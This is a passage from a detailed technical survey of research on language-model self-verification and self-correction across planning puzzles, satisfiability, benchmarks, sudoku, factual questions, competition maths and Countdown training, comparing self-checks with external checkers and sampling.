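| Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

Self-checking was thus nearly as good as checking with a program on both tasks. Lucky guesses can't explain the improvement, as they might with a program, because Gemini had to recognise the good plans itself. With one review per plan, GPT-4o's score on Blocksworld rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on this task.

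In a published example, Gemini rejected three plans in a row and correctly explained the fault each time. The first plan involved picking up a block after putting another on top of it. GPT-4 had not correctly explained the fault in any of its 40 plans with an impossible move.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered, using 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks. With the full instructions and one review per plan, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. It reached 74.4% without the definitions of the moves, and 64.0% when the three steps for checking a move were also removed. When the prompt only told Gemini to verify the plan with a chain of thought, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. Gemini also made far fewer calls in that version, which means it usually approved a plan early.

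They also ran Gemini with Stechly and colleagues' checking prompts. On puzzles in ordinary English, the plain prompt raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2%, and the step-by-step prompt raised it from 20.3% to 29.7%. On puzzles in a formal planning language, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%. The earlier prompts thus produced poor results in a second model too, but changing the notation was enough to produce a large gain.

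These results rule out the broad conclusion that language models can't check their own plans, but they don't show that a self-check is always safe. On the puzzles with three to seven blocks, Gemini reached 79.5% when it checked its own plans and 92.7% when the program checked them. Most of its checking errors were wrong plans that it accepted. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a prompting method that can surpass earlier results obtained with outside checkers.

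### Reasoning models

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave 600 Blocksworld puzzles to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% with one answer per puzzle, more than GPT-4 had solved with a program as the checker and 15 rounds. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles, and 37.3% when the researchers replaced the misleading words with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary puzzles that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves.

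This test used single answers, without a separate correction loop. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 puzzles so that no plan could reach the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible, but wrote a full plan for another 54. Any such plan must either contain a forbidden move or miss the goal, so a careful check of its own answers would have caught every one. On the puzzles with random strings, the model also declared 11.5% of solvable puzzles impossible.

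Results from 2025 suggest that a separate self-check adds little to a reasoning model's answer. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training that included reasoning. The training raised average problem-solving scores by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3, but it also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the benefit of self-checking.

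Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because reasoning models already check their work as they go. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for errors, the ones that remain are mostly those it tends to miss. Such phrases don't prove that the checks were any good, but the explanation fits Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rarely change an answer after reaching it.

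The same training made models better at checking answers from other model families. A user who has no checking program may therefore do better to have an unrelated model check the answer than to ask the same model twice. Gemini's large gains in Blocksworld don't contradict this, because the Gemini model tested was not a reasoning model and the prompt made it do a check it would otherwise have skipped.

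### Building the checker into the system

Stechly and colleagues recommend leaving the checking to programs wherever possible. Their template is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan, and a set of outside critics tests it. If any critic finds a fault, its feedback goes into the next prompt. The model can also help by turning a vague request into a precise problem or converting a plan into a format that the critics can read.

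The design guarantees that every accepted plan is correct, provided that the critics are sound and together cover everything the task requires. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that it doesn't guarantee the system will find a plan, since that depends on whether the model can generate a suitable candidate. For example, every answer the program accepted from GPT-4 was right, but GPT-4 still left 90% or more of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles unsolved in 15 rounds.

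There is little practical reason to use a language model for a puzzle like Blocksworld. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 puzzles in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds each and missed some. LLM-Modulo makes more sense where people can write checks but have no good solver, or where the request is in ordinary language. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies it to travel planning by turning the requirements for an itinerary into separate critics, with a limit of ten rounds.

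An outside checker can also be paired with a reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues report that adding one to o1 improved its results further and guaranteed that accepted answers were correct. A better model needs fewer attempts, but its users still need a way to identify the remaining errors.

Many tasks have no such checker. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati points out that it is easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic on tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into rules. Nobody can write a sound checker for these tasks, so there is no program to expose the model's errors.

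## Satisfiability puzzles and word games in 2026

If self-correction works because answers are easy to check, models should gain most from it on tasks whose answers are easiest to check. Stav and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with satisfiability puzzles, two collections of hard questions and three word games. All of the self-correction was intrinsic, meaning the models received no outside feedback.

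### A small puzzle and its check

A satisfiability puzzle with three variables might have these three clauses:

1. a or b
2. (not a) or c
3. (not b) or (not c)

Suppose a model sets all three variables to true. The first clause holds because a is true, and the second because c is true. The third fails because neither b nor c is false. Setting c to false would repair the third clause but break the second. Setting b to false instead satisfies all three clauses. An assignment with only b true also works.

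*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a short algorithm for checking an answer, which looks for a true term in each clause and returns the first clause that has none. One of Stav and colleagues' puzzles has 19 variables and 40 clauses containing 119 terms, so a program can check an answer in at most 119 steps. There are 524,288 possible assignments, and in a random formula of this shape about one in 600 would satisfy every clause.

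Models can get this check wrong. *SATQuest* (2025) reports that they often misread the "or" in a clause or confuse a variable with its negation. In their first prompt, Stav and colleagues remind the model that one true term is enough to satisfy a clause. In their revision prompt, they tell it to go through the clauses one by one, then confirm or correct the assignment. They used only puzzles that had a solution and stated this in the first prompt, so the models never had to consider whether a puzzle was impossible.

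### Five models on four sets of questions

The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, so Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it for three of the six benchmarks. All ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word.

Stav and colleagues tested the models on 234 satisfiability puzzles and on questions from two existing collections. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH; Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 23 reasoning tasks, from arithmetic with invented operations to recognising sarcasm. They used 400 multiple-choice questions and about 500 short-answer questions from BBEH. They also used 200 multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an expert-level test.

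For the satisfiability puzzles, the model reviewed and revised its answer in a single reply. For the other questions, it first wrote a critique, then used that critique to write a new answer. The table gives accuracy before and after revision.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
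| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The gains were statistically significant for all five models on satisfiability and on the short-answer questions, but for only two models on each of the multiple-choice sets.

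On the satisfiability puzzles, revision removed 46% of Mistral's errors, 74% of Claude Haiku's, 66% of DeepSeek's, 57% of Flash Lite's and all seven of Gemini 3 Pro's. The average is 68.5%, although Stav and colleagues report 65.66%. On the other three sets, revision removed at most 18% of any model's errors.

### Which answers the models changed

Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed from right to wrong as a share of all questions. For Mistral, this share was 2.1% on satisfiability and 6.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures understate the difference between the two tasks, because Mistral had far fewer right answers on the exam to begin with. The next table shows the share of right answers that each model made wrong and the share of wrong answers that it fixed.

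| Model | Satisfiability: spoiled | Satisfiability: fixed | Humanity's Last Exam: spoiled | Humanity's Last Exam: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On satisfiability puzzles, the models almost always kept their correct answers. Claude Haiku kept all 177 of its correct assignments, whereas GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct graph colouring in Stechly and colleagues' experiment. A program that stopped the models from revising correct answers would have raised Mistral's score by only about two points and any other model's by less than half a point.

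This result is better than one would expect from the work of Lu and colleagues, who found that models gained little from judging their own answers on any task, including 3-SAT. The clause-by-clause instructions may explain the difference, since similarly detailed instructions greatly improved Gemini's checking in Blocksworld.

### A second look or a second try

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with repeated sampling, so some of the gain on satisfiability may come from having another attempt. If all the puzzles were equally hard for a given model, then with two independent tries and a perfect checker, Mistral would score 57%, Claude Haiku 94%, DeepSeek 95% and Flash Lite 85%. With revision, they scored 65%, 94%, 93% and 83%, respectively. Only Mistral clearly did better than this estimate.

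The estimate overstates how well repeated sampling would do, because it ignores differences in difficulty and assumes a program that picks out the right answer, while the models in the experiment had to pick it out themselves. So the results are good evidence that the models could check their answers, but weak evidence that finding the faulty clause helped them write a better answer. A direct comparison with repeated sampling would need a higher temperature, since at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

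*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods such as Self-Refine with majority voting on maths problems, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei counted all the text a model wrote under each method, including critiques, and allowed the vote as many fresh answers as fit in the same amount of text. No method reliably beat the vote in any of 36 comparisons. With the largest model, Self-Refine scored 88.7% on GSM8K, the same as a single step-by-step answer, while the vote scored 92.3%.

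Other work from 2026 reports similar results. On competition maths, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reports that revising the first attempts added at most 2.5 points, while new attempts added 3.0 to 6.0. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds little benefit from self-revision after the first round, and recommends independent samples or outside checks instead. But these experiments used questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, so revision could still compare better with new attempts on satisfiability puzzles.

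### Gains from below chance

On Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score rose, even though four of the five changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. The way the exam was built helps explain this. Phan and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if several leading models did worse on it, on average, than random guessing. The questions have at least five options, so random guessing scores up to 20%, and four of Stav and colleagues' models started below that. A model that starts below chance can improve by changing its answers at random.

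Neither Mistral's nor Claude Haiku's gain from revising its answers is evidence that it recognised its errors. If Mistral had changed 63% of its answers, right and wrong alike, each to one of four other options picked at random, it would have fixed about 16% of its wrong answers and raised its score from 9.5% to about 18%. Its actual revisions raised the score to only 12.5%. The same calculation gives Claude Haiku about 20%, compared with its actual 13.5%. These estimates assume five options per question and would be lower if there were more.

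DeepSeek and Flash Lite did slightly better than random changes would predict, though each started with only about 30 right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the clearest sign of real correction, fixing 16% of its wrong answers when random changes would have fixed about 7%. However, it had more right answers to lose, and its score rose by just 1.2 points. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes at very low accuracy are not strong evidence of progress.

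### Does verifiability predict the gain?

Stav and colleagues also looked for a link between verifiability and gains within BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 tasks from 1 to 100 on how easily an answer could be verified without outside information and on how much reasoning the task required. They compared these scores with the five models' average gain on each task.

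Gains were larger on tasks that the judges considered easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation between gains and reasoning intensity was 0.54. Verifiability and reasoning intensity were only weakly correlated with each other (0.19), and a task's initial accuracy did not predict its gain (0.05). For individual models, the correlation between gains and verifiability ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku.

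| Task | Verifiability | Reasoning | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (deducing an arrangement from clues) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Finding errors in bracket matching | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 18 | 22 | −3.4 |
| Film recommendations | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The two judges largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 for verifiability, but they could share mistakes. They gave object counting a high score, although the usual way to check a count is to count again. Their scores also did not measure whether the five models could check the answers. Stav and colleagues treat this analysis as indicative only.

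Much of the correlation comes from the five tasks that the judges rated hardest to verify, which involve film recommendations, cartoon captions, sarcasm, sport and causal judgement. Across the other 18 tasks, the correlation is only about 0.32, which could easily be chance. Removing one end of a scale usually weakens a correlation, but the result suggests that verifiability mainly separates these softer tasks from the formal ones.

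Extra reasoning could produce the same pattern without any checking. Kazemi and colleagues compared a reasoning model, o3-mini, with an ordinary model, GPT-4o. The reasoning model's advantage was largest in counting, planning and arithmetic and smallest in humour, sarcasm and common sense. Neither model revised a finished answer in a separate step. A second pass may therefore help on formal tasks because it lets the model reason for longer.

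The prompts make this more likely. For the short-answer questions, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt added no information about the task, but this difference alone could improve the second answer. A weak first prompt inflated the gains in a similar way in the experiment with thirty required words. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the multiple-choice prompts differed in the same way and two of the models did slightly worse after revision.

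### Three word games

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. In Hangman, the player guesses one letter at a time. A model can check whether a proposed guess fits what it has learned so far, but not whether the guess is right.

Flash Lite changed 45% of its Wordle guesses and raised its average score from 0.088 to 0.275, where 1 means solving the puzzle on the first turn and 0 means failing. Claude Haiku's score rose from 0.307 to 0.365, but the other three models had no significant gain. Mistral's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0%, so some of the small differences are probably variation between runs. In Hangman, only DeepSeek improved significantly, from 42.5% to 51.7%.

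The revision prompts for both games present the guess as another player's suggestion. This may have helped, since Tsui found that models correct a mistake more readily when it appears in someone else's message.

Codenames has no comparable check, because the quality of a clue depends on how a guesser interprets it. The model sees six words and must give a one-word clue that points to three of them and not to the other three. In one game, the targets were "singer", "tattoo" and "long", and the decoys were "whiteboard", "rope" and "sole". The same model, in a separate role, then guesses the targets from the clue. It gains a point for each right word and loses one for each wrong word.

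Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues conclude that it replaced good clues along with bad ones. Flash Lite also changed most of its clues (85.0%), but its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Gemini 3 Pro changed only 38.4% and gained the most, rising from 1.890 to 2.068.

Codenames is the closest the experiment comes to an open-ended task, but the guesser's choices still produce a definite score. Stav and colleagues call the short-answer part of BBEH "open-ended", but each of its questions has a stored answer. They acknowledge that they did not test long-form writing, summaries or code. Their evidence on strictly verifiable tasks also comes from only one kind of puzzle.

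### When to keep the revision

Without a checking program, a user has to decide whether to trust a model's revised answer over its first. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) studied this choice with 29 open models and three sets of questions: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), GSM8K, and questions about whether given correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task pairs, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ.

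Some models rarely changed right answers to wrong ones on these tasks. On BoolQ, Olmo 3.1 32B did so for only 1.4% of its right answers, while it fixed 20.7% of its wrong ones. On GSM8K, the rates for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model were 4.2% and 48.1%. Models can therefore keep most of their right answers even on tasks without an easy check, although Stav and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. Their satisfiability results stand out more for how many errors the models fixed.

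Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on GSM8K in Zhang's data, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Poor first answers probably account for much of this gain. Qwen2.5 7B started at only 21.7% in the same experiment, but scored 88.7% when Mirzaei had it reason step by step on a sample of 150 GSM8K questions.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide whether to request a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. But a classifier can also block useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%.

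That last gain may be misleading. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause before revision, which suggests they gave the same answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder may simply have moved towards that answer. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

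## Sudoku, factual questions and competition maths: can a model recognise its own right answers?

Stav and colleagues' experiment couldn't fully separate the benefit of recognising a mistake from the benefit of having another try. In a cleaner test, the model writes all its answers first and then judges which to keep. The answers don't change after they are written, so any gain must come from the model's judgement. Song, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on more than 20 models in *Mind the Gap* (2024), using sudoku, factual questions and school maths.

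### The generation-verification gap

Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $g$ the model that judges them. In self-checking they are the same model. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy, $\hat{u}_g$ is the checker's score for an answer, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap is then the accuracy of the answers above the threshold minus the accuracy of all answers, averaged over the questions.

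A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. If $p(x)$ is the share of right answers to question $x$ before filtering and $q(x)$ is the share afterwards, the relative gap is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{q(x) - p(x)}{1 - p(x)}\right],$$

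where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to each of two puzzles. On the first, two answers are right, and the model keeps four, including both right ones, so accuracy rises from 20% to 50%. On the second, nine answers are right, and the model keeps eight, all of them right, so accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. The gap is the average gain, which is 20 points. The relative gap is the average of each gain as a share of the largest possible gain, here 30/80 and 10/10, which comes to about 69%.

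The generation-verification gap differs from the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues use, which pools the answers to all questions. For example, a model might always get half of the questions right and the other half wrong. If it accepts 90% of its answers to the first half and 30% of its answers to the second, then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a verifier gain of 25 points. But no question has both a right and a wrong answer to choose between, so the generation-verification gap is zero. Checking helps this model withhold wrong answers, which is useful, but asking it again would not produce any more right ones. In practice, the simpler verifier gain works fairly well. Lu and colleagues found that it predicted the actual improvement when they tested 144 pairings of solver and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem.

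Song and colleagues used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions, because instruction training may already include some self-checking. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Depending on the test, the model wrote only "Correct" or "Incorrect", wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament. The models scored leniently, giving ten out of ten more often than any other score.

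### Small sudokus

The sudoku test had 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid, each with one solution. Every row, column and two-by-two box must contain the digits 1 to 4. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% | +5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 3.3% | +1.2 |
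| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | 2.0% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | 0.0% | −0.9 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | 2.7% | −1.8 |

Song and colleagues conclude that only the largest models can use the check, and that those models improve by 50% to 300%. Most of the smaller ones gained almost nothing or lost a little. But size is not enough, since three of the large models in the table did worse after filtering. Filtering halved the accuracy of Llama-3 70B and quadrupled that of Llama-3.1 70B, although the two models are the same size and had solved about the same share of puzzles without it.

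This surprised Song and colleagues, because most of the models did improve on GSM8K, where checking an answer looks nearly as hard as finding one. They suggest that even an easy check takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen many worked checks of maths problems in their training text but few of sudokus. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

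The large percentage gains on sudoku are also due in large part to the low starting scores. On GSM8K, Qwen-2 72B started at 81.7% and gained only 2.5 points when it wrote a justification and a verdict. Yet its relative gap was 20.2%, almost the same as its 20.8% on sudoku. By this measure, the model made up about a fifth of its shortfall on both tasks, although only sudoku answers can be checked quickly using the prompt alone.

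Even the best result falls far short of a sound checker. About three quarters of the grids Qwen-2 72B kept were wrong, and a short program would have rejected every wrong one. If the puzzles were equally hard, these figures would mean the model was about 3.6 times as likely to keep a right grid as a wrong one.

The check is also longer for a model than it looks. Song and colleagues' worked example takes about 300 words to go through seven printed digits and twelve rows, columns and boxes. They capped replies at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some checks may have been cut off. The example also contains copying mistakes. The proposed first row is 3, 4, 1, 2, but the check reads it as 4, 3, 1, 2, and it also misreads the last digit of the grid. As a result, it reports that the answer keeps all the printed digits, when two have changed. The verdict of "Incorrect" is still right, because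 another row contains two 1s.

### Facts that a model half knows

For factual questions, Song and colleagues used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, so it had many right and wrong answers to sort. Filtering changed its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Across all the models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.8.

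Their explanation is that answering a trivia question depends only on whether the model has learned the fact. A model that has learned it will usually answer correctly, and one that hasn't can't recognise the right answer either. The comparison is weakened because the models wrote out their reasoning on the sudokus but gave only a bare verdict on the factual answers. But bare verdicts produced gains of several points for many models on GSM8K, so the method alone probably doesn't account for the difference.

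Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their models learned to confirm facts before they could produce them. When the team trained the models further on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off.

The same gap appears in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write the most about share prices and the least about lottery numbers. The gap appeared for facts with a moderate amount of coverage. The models could neither produce nor confirm facts with very little coverage, and they could do both for facts with a lot.

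For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When the question included a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it checked one right and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers this well, filtering them would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied these wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong answers are usually ones that it finds plausible. In another test, they asked models whether a particular song had held a particular place in the weekly Billboard chart. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. A model that makes a mistake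 about the chart may well name a song from an adjacent week and then approve it.

The two results are compatible, because a model can help settle an argument between two users about a fact and still be unable to tell which of its own guesses are right. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models can sort their own guesses this way. They found that more reasoning effort left overall accuracy about the same, both in producing facts and in judging them. This makes sense, because a model can't work out a fact from the question by following a procedure, as it can with a sudoku.

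### Competition maths

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a script with the answer key can mark it instantly. Without the key, there is generally no quick way to check the number, and the same is true of school word problems. The checker has to solve the problem again or go through the written solution line by line, which takes much the same skill as solving it.

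In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured how well models choose among their own answers to 86 AIME problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one for only 36 (41.9%). Jain reports that this was 36% of the possible improvement over a single answer, which implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. Choosing therefore added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

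Jain also reports that the gap between finding a right answer and choosing it grows as models get better at solving the problems. The comparison covers only two model families, so this is weak evidence of a trend. A checker from another family raised the score by 3.5 points (three of the 86 problems) when it was stronger than the solver and lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems) when it was weaker.

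A simple alternative to asking a model to judge its answers is to take a vote, choosing the most common one. Mirzaei compared the two methods by giving small Qwen2.5 models eight of their own answers and asking them to pick the best, then taking a vote among the same eight. With 1.5 billion parameters, the vote did better by 8.0 points on one set of maths questions and 11.3 on the other. With 7 billion, its lead shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Mirzaei also tested a method that asks the model whether its answer is correct and retries after a "no", but the smallest model answered "yes" on all 300 questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had also found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing one.

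How a model is asked to judge its answers also matters. In *V1* (2026), a model compares its answers two at a time, with most comparisons going to the pairs it is least sure about. On code and competition maths, this improved results by up to 10% over judging each answer separately.

A larger improvement came from using other models. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took 12 answers by Qwen3-235B to each of 60 AIME problems and compared ways of choosing among them. In one method, a panel of four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B itself, solved each problem independently without seeing the 12 candidates, and the panel's most common answer decided the choice.

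| How to choose among 12 answers | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AIME 2025 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores its own answers | 9 right | 10 right |
| Most common of the 12 answers | 11 right | 10 right |
| Agreement among four models | 17 right | 12 right |
| Perfect choice | 17 right | 13 right |

On the 2024 problems, the panel chose as well as anyone with the answer key could have, but it did so by solving the problems itself. The panel's most common answer, taken directly, was right on 21 of the 30 problems, more than a perfect choice among the 12 candidates could have reached. This is a good way to use four models, but the result is hardly evidence that checking an AIME answer is easier than finding one.

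### When solver and checker make the same mistakes

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. To test whether similarity was the cause, they measured how similar two models' written solutions were and compared this with how the models judged each other. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Among models from different families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose.

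The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and other models in its family, while it accepted slightly fewer from other families. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found on GSM8K that the gap in self-checking grew steadily with the compute used to train the model. Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues tested older models, and that their own results also showed larger gains for older families. The choice of measure probably explains some of the remaining difference, because Song and colleagues saw steady growth only in the relative gap. The absolute gap, which is closer to verifier gain, had no clear trend.

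Models may also prefer their own style of writing. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images by comparing how often models accepted their own answers and those of other models. The models favoured their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong. A general preference for familiar text would not produce that difference, but it would be expected if the same misreading led a model both to give a wrong answer and to approve it.

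Checkers in general also have more trouble catching a capable solver's mistakes. *Variation in Verification* had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1 8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Qwen3-32B is also more closely related to Qwen2.5-72B, so similarity may explain some of the gap, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice. A strong model that overlooks a case at the start tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound.

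Song and colleagues saw the same thing when they varied the solver and the checker separately. A stronger checker widened the gap, and a stronger solver narrowed it.

Problem difficulty mostly affects how checkers judge right answers, which they accepted less often on harder problems. One likely reason is that a checker often works out its own answer and compares the two. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a right one. For the same reason, a more capable checker helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest maths problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), however good the checker was at solving problems.

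These effects can make it sensible to use a cheaper model as the solver. On one group of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to spot.

Using a different model has its own limit, which is that models from different developers can share a mistake. Liu gives a formula for the worst case, in which all $M$ models on a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

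$$\text{shared-error floor} = s^M \cdot \mathbb{E}[(1 - p)^M].$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a model solves a given problem, and $s$ is the chance that a model which gets it wrong gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time and $s$ is one half. If all problems are equally hard, all four models give the same wrong answer 0.16% of the time. If they all solve the same 60% of the problems and fail on the rest, this happens 2.5% of the time. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, but agreement is much weaker evidence of a right answer in the second.

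In Liu's experiments, the panel never agreed on a wrong AIME answer. It did so on 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. Wrong answers coincide on multiple-choice tests partly because there are few wrong options to choose from. But Davidson and colleagues also found shared errors on share prices, where the range of possible answers is wide. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, yet they were both wrong more than twice as often as chance would predict.

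Whether checking is easier than solving therefore depends on who wrote the answer and who is checking it, as well as the task. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked both abilities during training and found that getting better at a task did not make a model correspondingly better at checking its own answers.

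## Countdown, where models are trained against a checker

Countdown is a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. Given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, a player might answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Some versions require the player to use every number and others don't, but in both a short program can check an answer using only the prompt. Finding an answer is much harder. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025) proves that Countdown is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large puzzle quickly.

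The experiments so far mostly tested models that had finished training. Researchers use Countdown mainly to study what a model learns when the check determines its reward during training.

### The check as a reward

Reinforcement learning on Countdown repeats four steps:

1. The model gets a puzzle and writes several answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program evaluates the final expression in each answer. The reward is 1 if the expression reaches the target with the permitted numbers, and 0 otherwise.
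3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of accepted answers more likely and the text of rejected answers less likely.
4. The model moves on to new puzzles.

Nobody has to write solutions or grade answers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others for the same puzzle. If answer $j$ has reward $r_j$, and the group has mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's weight is

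$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

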